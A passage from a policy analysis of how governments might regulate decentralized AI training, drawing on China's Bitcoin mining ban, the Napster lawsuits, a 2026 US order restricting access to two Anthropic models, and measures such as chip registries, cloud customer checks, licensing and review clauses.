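The regulator would lose most if users and funds shifted to a network with no operator. Even if the machines stayed in the country, nobody could file a report or carry out an order to stop, and the regulator might not learn that a run had started. Today's projects still have companies behind them, so a rule that hastened this shift would do lasting damage.

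### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that guess answers to a numerical puzzle, and the network pays whoever finds a valid answer first. The network's speed, or hashrate, is measured in exahashes (10^18 guesses) per second. China hosted more mining than any other country until Beijing banned cryptocurrency trading and mining in 2021 over concerns about financial stability and energy use (South China Morning Post, 2025).

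The best figures on what followed come from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, which collected miners' locations from four mining pools (groups of miners who combine their machines and share the income). The table gives each country's reported share of world mining.

| Country | September 2019 | April 2021, before the ban | August 2021, just after | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
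| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | – | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

China's share of bitcoin mining had been falling for well over a year before the ban (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). The ban therefore did not cause all of the later shift to the United States.

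China's ban on Bitcoin mining still had a large immediate effect. The network's computing speed, or hashrate, fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share before the ban. Rauchs (2021) took this in *Geographic shift* as a sign that Chinese miners had all stopped at about the same time. The hashrate reached its low of 57 exahashes a second on 27 June. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), it had recovered to 194 by 21 December, almost its old level, and set a record of 248 the following February.

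Much of the lost activity reappeared abroad. Mining in the United States rose from 26 exahashes a second in June to 43 in August and 71 in January. Kazakhstan also gained quickly, but then suffered repeated power outages. Its government raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones, so miners who had moved there from China soon faced restrictions again.

Some mining in China also resumed, or had never stopped. The pools reported no Chinese mining in July and August, then 30 exahashes a second in September, about 22% of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubted that anyone could find or build that many sites in a month. It thought it more likely that many miners had kept working throughout and were missing from the pools' location data. The zero in the table is therefore probably too low.

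China's share for January 2022 works out at about 40 exahashes a second. DSHR's Blog's *The Great Mining Migration* (2021), which quotes the Cambridge data, gives China 70.9 exahashes a second in May 2021, just before the ban. On these figures, the ban had removed a little under half of China's mining after seven months. The estimate is rough because the pools covered only about 37% of the network when the centre first published the data, and some miners' locations were wrong. Four years later, with the ban still in force, China's share was 14%, according to a different tracker cited by the South China Morning Post.

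China's ban on cryptocurrency mining reduced mining in the country but made the rest harder for the authorities to monitor. Officials had been able to ask mining companies what they were running, but miners who continued after the ban had a strong incentive to avoid them.

### Why AI training would move differently

Bitcoin mining is unusually portable. Before China's ban, many Chinese miners moved their machines each year between Xinjiang, which has coal power, and Sichuan, which has cheap hydropower in the rainy season. Rauchs reported that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% over the 2020 wet season. Each machine also makes its guesses almost independently, so a miner needs little more than electricity and a modest internet connection. Participants in decentralized training, however, have to exchange large updates regularly and stay synchronized.

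Mining machines can only mine, so their owners had to move them, sell them or defy the ban. AI chips can do many kinds of work, so if a government banned decentralized training, the owner of an eight-chip server could rent it to a business the next day. Fewer machines would leave the country than under the mining ban, though the training network could replace the ones it lost with machines elsewhere.

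Training may be easier to move than mining in one respect. Participants can rent servers, so a project could shift its work to a provider in another country without shipping hardware. The supply of suitable chips would limit this.

Anyone can estimate the Bitcoin network's total speed from its public records, so researchers could tell that mining had recovered even when they didn't know where it was happening. Nobody publishes a comparable total for AI training, so a government that banned decentralized runs and then heard of no more of them could not tell whether they had stopped or moved.

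### Napster and the networks that followed

The Napster case shows how enforcement can change the design of a technology. Napster's users sent music files directly to each other, but the company's own servers kept the list of who had which file, so record companies could sue the company and courts could shut the servers down. After an injunction in early 2001, home use of Napster in 14 countries fell from 6.3 billion minutes in February to 2.2 billion in June, according to ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps*. The service went offline in July.

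Users moved to other systems within months. Adweek reported that the research firm Webnoize counted more than three billion files downloaded on four of them in August 2001, compared with 2.8 billion on Napster in February, its peak month. One of the four, Gnutella, had no central list. Another, FastTrack, came from an Amsterdam company that licensed its software to services such as Kazaa and Grokster. In October the FastTrack network typically had 1.3 million users online at once, approaching Napster's record of 1.57 million, according to idobi's *Webnoize Estimates Two Billion Files Downloaded Using Napster Alternatives*.

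These figures show that the new networks replaced Napster, but not that total use rose, because the comparison leaves out the files that the four systems must already have carried in February. Lawsuits did have some effect. Roger Clarke cites estimates that FastTrack's users fell from 5.5 million in mid-2003 to 4 million in early 2004, which observers attributed to publicity about lawsuits. But all such networks together still had close to 10 million simultaneous users.

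The longer record suggests that enforcement failed. By 2005 courts had held the companies behind five major services liable for their users' copying, and all five had effectively left the market. Giblin (2012), in *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities*, found that more file-sharing programs were available in 2007 than ever before, and that the average number of people using them at any one time was again about 10 million. She had no reliable count of programs, so she used SourceForge, which hosts open software projects. It listed 2,180 file-sharing projects in October 2007 and 3,502 fourteen months later. If both user estimates are right, simultaneous use had levelled off since 2004, but more developers were building the tools.

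Giblin shows that file-sharing developers studied each court decision and wrote their next program to avoid liability under it. The designers of Grokster and Morpheus did this so well that the US Supreme Court had to adopt a new theory of liability to defeat them. Giblin draws on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that copyright law relied on gatekeepers, the few firms able to copy works on a mass scale. Wu wrote that gatekeeper rules "depend on a specialized good or service remaining specialized". File sharing gave anyone with a home computer the ability to copy on that scale.

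Rules on AI training also rely on gatekeepers, but training still depends on specialised hardware. Sharing a song cost a Napster user almost nothing, whereas a participant in Covenant-72B needed a server worth at least $250,000. File-sharing users also gave copies away and, according to Wu, saw little wrong in it, while many contributors to AI networks expect payment. The file-sharing precedent would become much more relevant if small consumer machines could train strong models, and Pluralis-8B is an early step in that direction.

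Even if a training network had no operator, a regulator might still have influence over the exchanges where its contributors sell their tokens. Contributors who earn tokens have to sell some of them to pay for electricity or rent, and *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News* (2020) concluded that cryptocurrency markets rely on regulated financial institutions to operate. A network of unpaid volunteers would not depend on exchanges, but it would find it harder to attract data-center hardware.

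### The 2026 access order

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two leading AI models, and some investors took this as a reason to back decentralized ones. According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and a US official confirmed the order. Earlier American controls had covered the chips and tools behind AI rather than access to the models. Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a way to bypass a safeguard that kept Fable 5 from finding software weaknesses, and it considered the problem narrow.

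The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. Many of the company's foreign employees would also lose access, CNN reported (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*). The department eased some of the limits on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to address the security risks and work with the government on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Bloomberg).

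Bittensor, the blockchain network that coordinated Covenant-72B, pays contributors in a token called TAO. During the dispute, TAO's price rose by nearly 30% in five days, according to BeInCrypto's *Grayscale Named Its Decentralized AI Pick*. Zach Pandl, head of research at the asset manager Grayscale, presented decentralized AI as a major opportunity amid Anthropic's troubles. The argument is that customers who believe a government can switch off a central provider overnight will want a provider that no government can switch off.

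Grayscale has a financial interest in this argument. It sells cryptocurrency investments and had filed papers with the US securities regulator for a Grayscale Bittensor Trust, according to its *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving*. TAO's price also swings for many other reasons. It reached $757 in March 2024 and traded near $360 in September 2025, according to Fortune (2025). A five-day rise, without a comparison to other tokens, is weak evidence that the order raised the price.

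Token prices also don't measure training compute. A higher price raises the value of what contributors earn, so a lasting increase could draw more chips into the network. But people may buy a token only because they expect others to buy it later. Six months after the order, the largest published decentralized pretraining run still appeared to be Covenant-72B, which finished before the order. The order lasted only 18 days, so it could hardly have changed anyone's hardware plans, and its effect on training is unknown.

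Customers who lost Fable 5 had better alternatives than a decentralized model that performs about as well as one from 2023. Anthropic's other models and its rivals' products stayed available. Critics thought the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). At present, strict limits on American models would more likely send users to foreign companies than to volunteer networks. That would also reduce American regulators' influence, though a foreign company is easier to identify and contact than a volunteer network.

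### How chips limit displacement

A developer who moves abroad still has to find chips there, because spreading a run over the internet does not reduce the compute it needs. Kryś and colleagues therefore do not expect export controls to matter less in the foreseeable future. By the earlier estimate, even a 100-day run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 2,300 B200 chips. A government that controls the sale of these chips can make some destinations much less attractive.

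Kryś and colleagues also suggest targeting the controls more precisely. Low-communication methods let machines train together over slow links between sites, but the chips inside each machine must still exchange data quickly. Controls could therefore cover the chips' memory speed and the equipment that connects chips within a machine, as well as the chips themselves.

Export controls keep new chips out of particular countries, but they don't stop a developer from moving to a country that can buy chips freely, or participants from using chips they already own. Many countries could also obtain the 2,300 chips needed for a run at the EU threshold, since that is a tiny part of the world's supply. Export controls therefore limit displacement best for the largest runs, which also matter most. They have a clearer legal basis for chips than for models because, as Ghaffary and Eastland noted, the Anthropic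 order raised doubts about whether the law allows the government to control access to a model this way.

### When to wait and when to act together

Displacement weakens a national ban. Suppose a country hosts a share s of some activity, and a fraction d of that activity moves abroad after a ban. Worldwide activity then falls by s × (1 − d). If a country hosts 40% and half of it moves, the world total falls by 20%. If all of it moves, the total does not fall at all. Worldwide Bitcoin mining had nearly recovered by December 2021, though part of the recovery came from new machines rather than relocated ones.

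China could still claim a benefit, because mining that moved abroad no longer used Chinese electricity. A country that drives out AI training gains much less. Its regulator can no longer observe the project, and if the developer publishes the finished model, anyone there can download it, with whatever dangers it carries.

This favors waiting when the models are too weak to add much risk, the companies behind them still answer regulators' letters, and other countries would accept those companies. All three conditions broadly hold for decentralized training in late 2026. A national ban now would give up information about runs that pose little danger, and might speed the move to networks without operators.

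The same reasoning favors joint action once a decentralized network could train a model with dangerous abilities. National limits would then fail because developers would move abroad, but limits shared by several countries would leave them fewer places to go. The countries that make advanced chips and those that host most of them would matter far more than the rest. They could agree on what size of training run deserves attention and share what they learn, so that at least one government would still have a record of a project that crossed a border. This would not require the halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

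Displacement can also be a reason to act early, because developers choose a network's structure while it is small. Once a network can run without an operator, a later agreement cannot easily give it one. Similarly, court rulings against Napster's successors did not bring back a company that controlled file sharing.

### Why reporting displaces less than a ban

A ban takes away everything a project could earn or achieve by staying, so moving is worthwhile even if it is expensive. Reporting requires only time and money, so most developers will stay if it is less of a burden than moving. A short form for small projects keeps that burden low.

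In *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, Feinstein and Werbach (2021) used data on regulations worldwide to examine whether trading moved after important announcements. They found almost no effect from either new licensing systems or enforcement against money laundering, and concluded that capital flight should not be a first-order concern. Traders can change exchanges far more easily than developers can move a project and its hardware, so rules of this kind would probably displace training even less.

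The finding of no effect is limited to Bitcoin and Ethereum, which dominate trading, and Feinstein and Werbach (2020) acknowledge in *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* that some exchanges serving US customers avoid listing certain tokens. Other evidence shows that money does cross borders when a government threatens severe restrictions. When China hinted at strict rules around the end of January 2017, Bitcoin trading shifted heavily towards other Asian currencies, according to a VoxEU column by Auer and Claessens.

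The type of rule seems to explain much of the difference. *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News* found that news of general bans, or of applying securities law, hurt markets most. News of money-laundering rules hurt them less, and news of legal frameworks written for cryptocurrencies coincided with strong gains. Prices reflect investors' expectations rather than where activity goes, but these results fit the view that businesses accept clear duties and try to escape prohibitions.

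Reporting duties could still drive away developers who don't want anyone to be responsible for their network, even if the form is short. A regulator wouldn't know about these projects under a ban either, but under a reporting duty it would still know about the companies willing to comply, which include most of those that could assemble thousands of chips.

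## Which measures should start now, and which should wait?

Governments should start now on measures that gather information or take years to build, such as hiring technical staff, checking large cloud customers and recording where advanced chips go. Licenses and bans can wait because they cost far more, are harder to undo, and nobody could enforce them on a scattered network without the information the cheaper measures provide. By December 2026 the United States had begun to set up some of the cheaper measures to keep chips away from China, but these would reveal little about a volunteer network whose members are American or European.

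### The Collingridge dilemma and option value

In a 1980 book, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can easily change its direction but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Decentralized training is still young. A few startups run it, and a legislature could settle with one law whether every network needs a responsible operator. But it would have to decide on evidence from about four runs, none of which produced a model as strong as those that anyone can download.

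One common answer is the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form requires developers to prove that a technology is safe before they use it. Collingridge preferred trial and error in small steps, with flexible designs, quick learning and little harm from each mistake. The same advice applies to rules, so a government that is unsure should choose rules that it can correct and can learn from before its next decision.

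Arrow and Fisher (1974) give a more exact version of this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Nobody can restore the land after building on it, but an owner who waits can still build later, and may by then know more about what the untouched land is worth. Waiting therefore has a value beyond the benefits that people expect from the wilderness today, because it keeps the choice open. This option value, more precisely called quasi-option value, does not depend on a dislike of risk, so even a decision-maker who cares only about average results should count it.

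The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines quasi-option value as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the outcome is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more.

Both sides of the debate about decentralized training can appeal to option value. Nobody can recall the published weights of a dangerous model, which favors acting before one exists. But policy costs can also be irreversible, according to the OECD. A ban could break up a research community or push developers towards networks without operators, and repealing it would not reverse either effect. Option value therefore counts against any step that closes off a later choice, whether a developer or a legislature takes it.

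Arrow and Fisher's result also assumes that information arrives over time whatever the owner decides about the land, which Hanemann (1985) calls "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. That assumption fails for decentralized training. A government learns little just by waiting, because nobody has to tell it anything. It learns more if it pays for monitoring, and less if a ban leads people to hide their training runs.

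### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when monitoring is better than both a full rule and plain waiting. Suppose a dangerous decentralized model arrives with probability p and would do harm worth 100 if nobody acted.

A full rule costs 10. If it is in force early, it prevents all the harm, so the total cost is 10 whether or not the threat arrives. A government that waits pays nothing unless the threat arrives, which happens with probability p. It then pays 10 for a rule that comes too late to prevent harm of 50, so its expected cost is 60p. A government that monitors pays 1 at once. If the threat arrives, the government gets a warning and pays 10 for a rule that comes in time to limit the harm to 10, so its expected cost is 1 + 20p.

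| Probability of the threat | Full rule now | Wait | Monitor | Monitor, but miss half of threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 30% | 10 | 18 | 7 | 13 |
| 60% | 10 | 36 | 13 | 25 |

Monitoring costs less than waiting if 1 + 20p is smaller than 60p, which holds when p is above 2.5%. It costs less than the full rule if 1 + 20p is smaller than 10, which holds when p is below 45%. Monitoring is therefore the best choice when p is between 2.5% and 45%. A government that could not monitor should wait if p is below about 17% and adopt the full rule if p is higher.

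If monitoring misses half of all threats, those cases turn out as badly as they would under waiting. The expected cost of monitoring rises to 1 + 40p, and the range of probabilities in which it is the best choice shrinks to between 5% and 22.5%. That range disappears only if monitoring catches fewer than 15% of threats. Monitoring could also cost more than assumed, but at a probability of 10%, perfect monitoring would remain the best choice as long as it cost less than 4.

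The size of the harm matters more. If all the harm figures are ten times larger, monitoring is best only when the chance is between 0.25% and about 8%. People who think the harm could be human extinction and the chance is at least 10% can accept every step of the example and still choose the full rule.

The example leaves out several things that would change the result. It assumes that the full rule works perfectly, although developers may move abroad or hide, and that monitoring never raises a false alarm. If monitoring led to an unnecessary rule in a fifth of the cases without a threat, its expected cost at a probability of 10% would rise from 3 to 4.8, still below the 6 for waiting. Nobody knows p, or whether monitoring really costs a tenth as much as a rule. The totals also combine burdens that fall on different groups, since small developers would bear much of the cost of a rule and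 the public would bear the harm. Most importantly, the example assumes that a government would have time to act on a warning.

### The lead-time rule

A measure's lead time is the time between the decision to adopt it and when it starts working. If the lead time is longer than the shortest credible time until the threat arrives, a government should start building the measure now. Otherwise, the government can safely wait until the earliest credible arrival date minus the lead time.

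On the earlier projections, a decentralized network could match a mid-2025 frontier model as early as late 2027, about a year after December 2026. A government should therefore already be building any measure it wants that would take more than a year to put in place.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a reason to use the earliest date instead of the most likely one. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what abilities a model will have before its training ends, so governments may not realize they have passed a point of no return until afterwards. Barnett, who works at MIRI, judges each development by whether governments could still impose an agreement like the one MIRI proposes. He considers it almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model, and difficult to reverse advances in low-communication training or the spread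 of untracked chips. In his view, a country that refuses foreign inspectors can still admit them later.

He also cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by anywhere from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the 60-fold rate, decentralized projects would match the models of mid-2025 by about the middle of 2027, even if their compute grew only fivefold a year. The modest results of Covenant-72B make this unlikely, because they suggest that such projects have gained far less than that from better algorithms.

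The lead-time rule is weak because it depends on what counts as "credible". Anyone can propose an earlier date for a threat, and if the threat might arrive tomorrow, the rule would justify starting every measure today. The rule also doesn't settle whether a measure is worth its cost. It works best for cheap measures, because starting them too soon wastes little money. For expensive measures, a government can instead shorten the lead time by drafting the law, choosing the agency and testing the forms in advance.

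Deciding on a measure can take longer than carrying it out. Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to track exported AI chips, in May 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress had still not passed it in early December 2026, about 19 months later. A government that expects to need a new law has to include the time needed to pass it in its schedule.

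### A ladder of measures

The measures in the table run roughly from the cheapest to the most restrictive. The lead times for tracking, staff and licensing are rough judgments, as are the burdens.

| Measure | Lead time | Burden on small projects | Reversibility | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tracking of runs | Weeks to months | None | Easy | Private groups such as Epoch AI do it |
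| Technical staff | About a year | None | Easy | EU, US and UK lacked a way to verify reported compute in April |
| Whistleblower channels | 4 months after a law passes | None | Easy | US Senate passed a bill on chip smuggling in May |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | 3 months for existing services; longer to pool records | Low | Fairly easy | US rule covers customers tied to China and some other countries |
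| Chip registries and location checks | Up to a year after a law passes | Low | Fairly easy | US bill close to passage |
| Compute meters inside chips | 5.5 to 8 years | Low | Hard once built in | Research stage |
| Cluster registration | About a year | Low if it covers only large clusters | Easy | US duty revoked; Malaysia plans disclosure |
| Licensing of training runs | Two years or more | High | Partial | Not required by the EU or California thresholds |
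| Ban above a compute limit | At least as long as the tracking it needs | Very high | Poor | Proposals such as MIRI's |

Public tracking means collecting what projects announce about their parameters, training text and machines, and using this information to estimate their compute. It costs developers nothing. Projects that seek contributors and investors have good reason to publish these figures, but tracking will miss projects that don't publish them.

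An agency needs technical staff who can check the announcements, tell a brief demonstration with 107 billion parameters from a serious training run, and question a company about its records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own reports of compute and had no independent technical way to verify them. Staff are useful whichever rules follow, and if decentralized training stalls, they can help oversee large companies.

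Whistleblowers can reveal runs that no outsider would notice. Rahman recommends encouraging them, along with chip tracking and forensic accounting (following a project's money). Within 120 days of becoming law, an American bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would set up a secure channel for reporting illegal chip exports. Credible reports would have to lead to an investigation within 60 days, and an informant could receive 10% to 30% of any fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

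That reward would work poorly for a volunteer network. The bill covers only export violations, and a network without an operator may have nobody to fine, so an informant would earn nothing. A channel for reporting hidden training runs would need fixed rewards, and it should also accept reports from people who aren't employees, such as network participants or cloud provider technicians.

### Customer checks

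Cloud providers already record which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they use. Ansari rates monitoring through these records as possible today, because providers need them for billing and fraud detection. Customer checks also collect the customer's identity, owners and stated purpose. A provider could also add up each customer's chip-hours and warn when the total neared a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Heim and colleagues would apply the checks only to direct buyers of large amounts of AI computing, not to ordinary consumers.

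Checks on large customers would miss a decentralized run whose participants are all small customers. Software that classifies what chips are doing only partly helps. Ansari cites tests in which it recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody in those tests was trying to hide the training, and accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers. Pooling records about small customers would reveal more but increase the risk of leaking private information. A sensible first step is to check large customers now and agree on a format in which providers could share records later.

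The US Commerce Department began a large experiment of this kind in November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the department's new rule covers data centers anywhere in the world that receive certain advanced chips under American export controls. A supplier needs a license if it knows the data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a license. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must ask about a data center's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

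The limit is the computing power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Covenant-72B was trained on about 135 chips at a time, equal to roughly 300 H100s and well under the limit. At that run's efficiency, a customer just below the limit would need nearly two years to perform 10^25 FLOP. The limit would therefore catch any single restricted customer who tried to complete a run of that size in a few months.

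The rule also corrects a flaw in President Biden's 2023 order, which defined a cluster as being in a single location. It adds up capacity across linked data centers, including sites connected digitally to share resources or balance workloads, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A similar definition could cover many sites in a decentralized run. But as written, the rule depends on the customer's country, so it would not reach a network of American, European and Indian volunteers.

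The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the department had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and had urged Congress to extend its powers. If a court decided that Congress had to act first, it could strike down these customer checks along with the rule. A legislature that wants the checks to last should write them into law.

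### Chip registries and location checks

A registry assigns every advanced chip an identity and records its path from the factory to its owner to disposal. Barnett expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than finding those already sold, because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips. Each year of delay adds chips that inspectors would have to find later. A registry therefore passes the lead-time test even if nobody yet knows how the records will be used.

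A location check shows whether a chip is still where the owner claims. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away, and replies to several servers narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take several dozen servers and less than $1 million over several years. A cheater could try to relay the signals through equipment elsewhere, but would struggle to do so without adding delay.

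Industry has disputed whether the method is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking duties in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, reported that Nvidia representatives had privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that they could do the tracking. Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence that tracking is feasible. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the company would require specialist AI cloud firms outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

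The Chip Security Act is fairly loose. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 without making location tracking or remote shut-off compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, writes that the committee's text lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspection. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled visit. Her objection is fair, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

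In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The committee's text gives the department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism, so the requirement might not begin until December 2027. By about then, under the fastest projections, decentralized projects would match the models of mid-2025. The requirement would also cover only chips sent abroad, although most of the world's AI chips are in American data centers. A country that wants to know about training within its borders would also need a domestic registry.

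Even a perfect location check can't show what a chip is doing, so some researchers propose tamper-resistant meters inside chips to count operations. H100 chips already have counters, but they were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the meters, and that it would take 4 more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began in December 2026, the meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 on that estimate.

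That is too late for any threat that arrives in the 2020s. Governments that may want the option in the 2030s should fund the research now, but they should not rely on having the option before then when they plan for decentralized training.

One of Barnett's recommendations goes beyond tracking. He would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offer them remote access to large data centers instead. This would keep the hardware in a few places that inspectors can visit. It would also take away the independent machines that volunteer networks depend on, so a government should require the same standard of evidence for it as for a restriction on training.

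### Cluster registration

Cluster registration would restore the requirement in Biden's 2023 order that owners of large groups of chips report them. That order lasted less than 15 months, which gave officials little time to find out whether owners reported accurately, so it is weaker evidence than Ansari claims that such reporting is administratively workable. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

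Registration imposes little burden as long as it covers only large clusters, and it would give a government a list of the sites that could host a large training run. But it would have to cover single servers with eight chips to find the participants in a run like Covenant-72B. That would burden thousands of businesses, universities and laboratories to find a few dozen machines.

Electricity records would not help much at that scale. Training BLOOM, a large open model, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. Spread over 17 sites, the average number of peers whose contributions counted in the Covenant-72B run, the same load would be about 9 kilowatts a site. No published study has measured how often power monitoring wrongly flags other computing as AI training.

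Rahman proposes limits on memory as well as computing power for unregistered clusters. A memory limit makes sense for runs where each participant holds a full copy of the model, because a large model would not fit on a small machine. It would do less against Pluralis's method, which splits the model across machines. Governments should therefore register large clusters now and test memory limits before relying on them.

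### Licensing and bans

A license would require a developer to get permission before starting a training run, whereas the European and Californian thresholds only impose duties on large models. Building a licensing system takes time. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until two years later.

A license that depends on training compute is also easy to avoid. Ansari summarizes research identifying four ways around compute thresholds. A developer can improve an existing model with a small additional run, transfer abilities from a stronger model, enlarge a model after training a smaller version below the threshold, or use more compute when the model runs. A volunteer network could readily use the first by starting from a strong open-weight model.

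A legislature can pass a ban quickly, but the ban works only once authorities can detect violations. An effective ban therefore takes at least as long as building the tracking it relies on. Without tracking, a ban would restrict startups that cooperate with officials but miss networks that hide. Governments can sensibly prepare now by building the tracking, drafting the ban and deciding which agency would enforce it. A legislature could also pass a restriction that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, though it would have to choose that event well.

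### Proportionality

The EU's treaties require EU action to be proportionate, and the courts check three things. A measure must be suitable, meaning it can achieve its aim; necessary, meaning no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well; and not excessive, meaning its disadvantages are in proportion to the aim.

A ban on permissionless training would be a poor choice in 2026 for three reasons. Developers could move abroad, so it might not reduce the risk. Tracking and customer checks would serve much of the same purpose at a lower cost. A ban would also end useful research to prevent models that add little to what anyone can already download. A short registration form for runs above 10^24 FLOP would be better, since it would cost little and give governments information they lack.

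The result could change if a network came close to a dangerous ability that no published model had. A restriction could then prevent more harm, and officials might already know that lighter measures had failed.

Judges might uphold even a weakly justified ban. In 1990 the EU's Court of Justice applied the test to a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming and upheld the ban, although the industry disputed the science. The court gives lawmakers wide discretion over complex questions and steps in only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. The test is therefore more useful to people writing AI rules than to developers hoping to overturn them.

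Heim and colleagues reason similarly. They would exempt small-scale computing and restrict activity in advance only where the harm could be too large to compensate for afterwards. For other harms, they prefer penalties after the fact. They also recommend public consultation, whistleblower protection and a right to go to court, because officials can abuse control over computing power.

### Review and sunset clauses

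A rule on decentralized training will probably need changes within a few years, so the law should settle in advance who can change it. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission must keep the compute thresholds up to date and can amend them without a new act of the European Parliament, although the Parliament and the member states' governments can object. The Act does not set a date or a formula for these updates.

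California's Senate Bill 53 sets a yearly review date, but the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. A stronger clause would combine a fixed review date with an agency that can change technical details itself. The agency should also have to explain publicly why it leaves a number unchanged.

The Commerce Department used a faster procedure for its rule on remote access. It issued an interim final rule, which takes effect first and is open to comment afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. Affected companies therefore have to comply before officials have answered their objections. That is acceptable for a reporting duty that officials can withdraw without lasting damage, but a ban adopted in the same way could drive projects abroad before the comment period ended.

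A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, which can help clear away rules that are no longer enforced. In January 2025, the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, which set export limits for most of the world. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. For those 18 months, companies had to plan around a rule that officials had abandoned.

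An expiry date suits a license or a ban, because supporters have to defend the measure again with newer evidence and win a vote to keep it. The vote may not bring a fresh look, since legislatures often renew laws out of habit. The US Congress gave many of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made most of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date suits a reporting duty less well, because if the legislature failed to act in time, officials would stop receiving information about training runs while the runs continued to grow.

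## Which indicators should trigger stronger measures?

Governments should watch several indicators at once, because compute figures alone would not show a change in who controls a network. A published decentralized run of 10^24 FLOP, about twice the training compute of Covenant-72B, is a reasonable trigger for registering large clusters. However, it would give too little warning if runs went back to growing 20-fold a year. Restrictions on training need stronger evidence about both what a model can do and whether anyone can still stop the network.

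### What makes a signpost useful

A signpost is an observable quantity that shows which way a development is heading. A trigger is a value of that quantity, set in advance, at which a government adopts a specified measure. Planners use both when they cannot predict the future well enough to set a schedule. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, applied them to water management in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. For each measure, they asked under what conditions it would stop meeting its objectives and which measures could then replace it. A dike might be high enough until 2040 if the sea rises quickly and until 2080 if it rises slowly, but it becomes too low at the same sea level in both cases. Officials therefore watch the sea level and start building before it reaches that point.

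Reporting duties for decentralized training have a similar limit. They stop working when networks can run without a company to file the report, whatever year that happens. Unlike the sea, though, developers react to being measured. Projects now have good reason to look large, because size attracts contributors and investors. Once a certain size brought legal duties, some would try to look small, for example by stopping just below the trigger or calling one long run several short ones.

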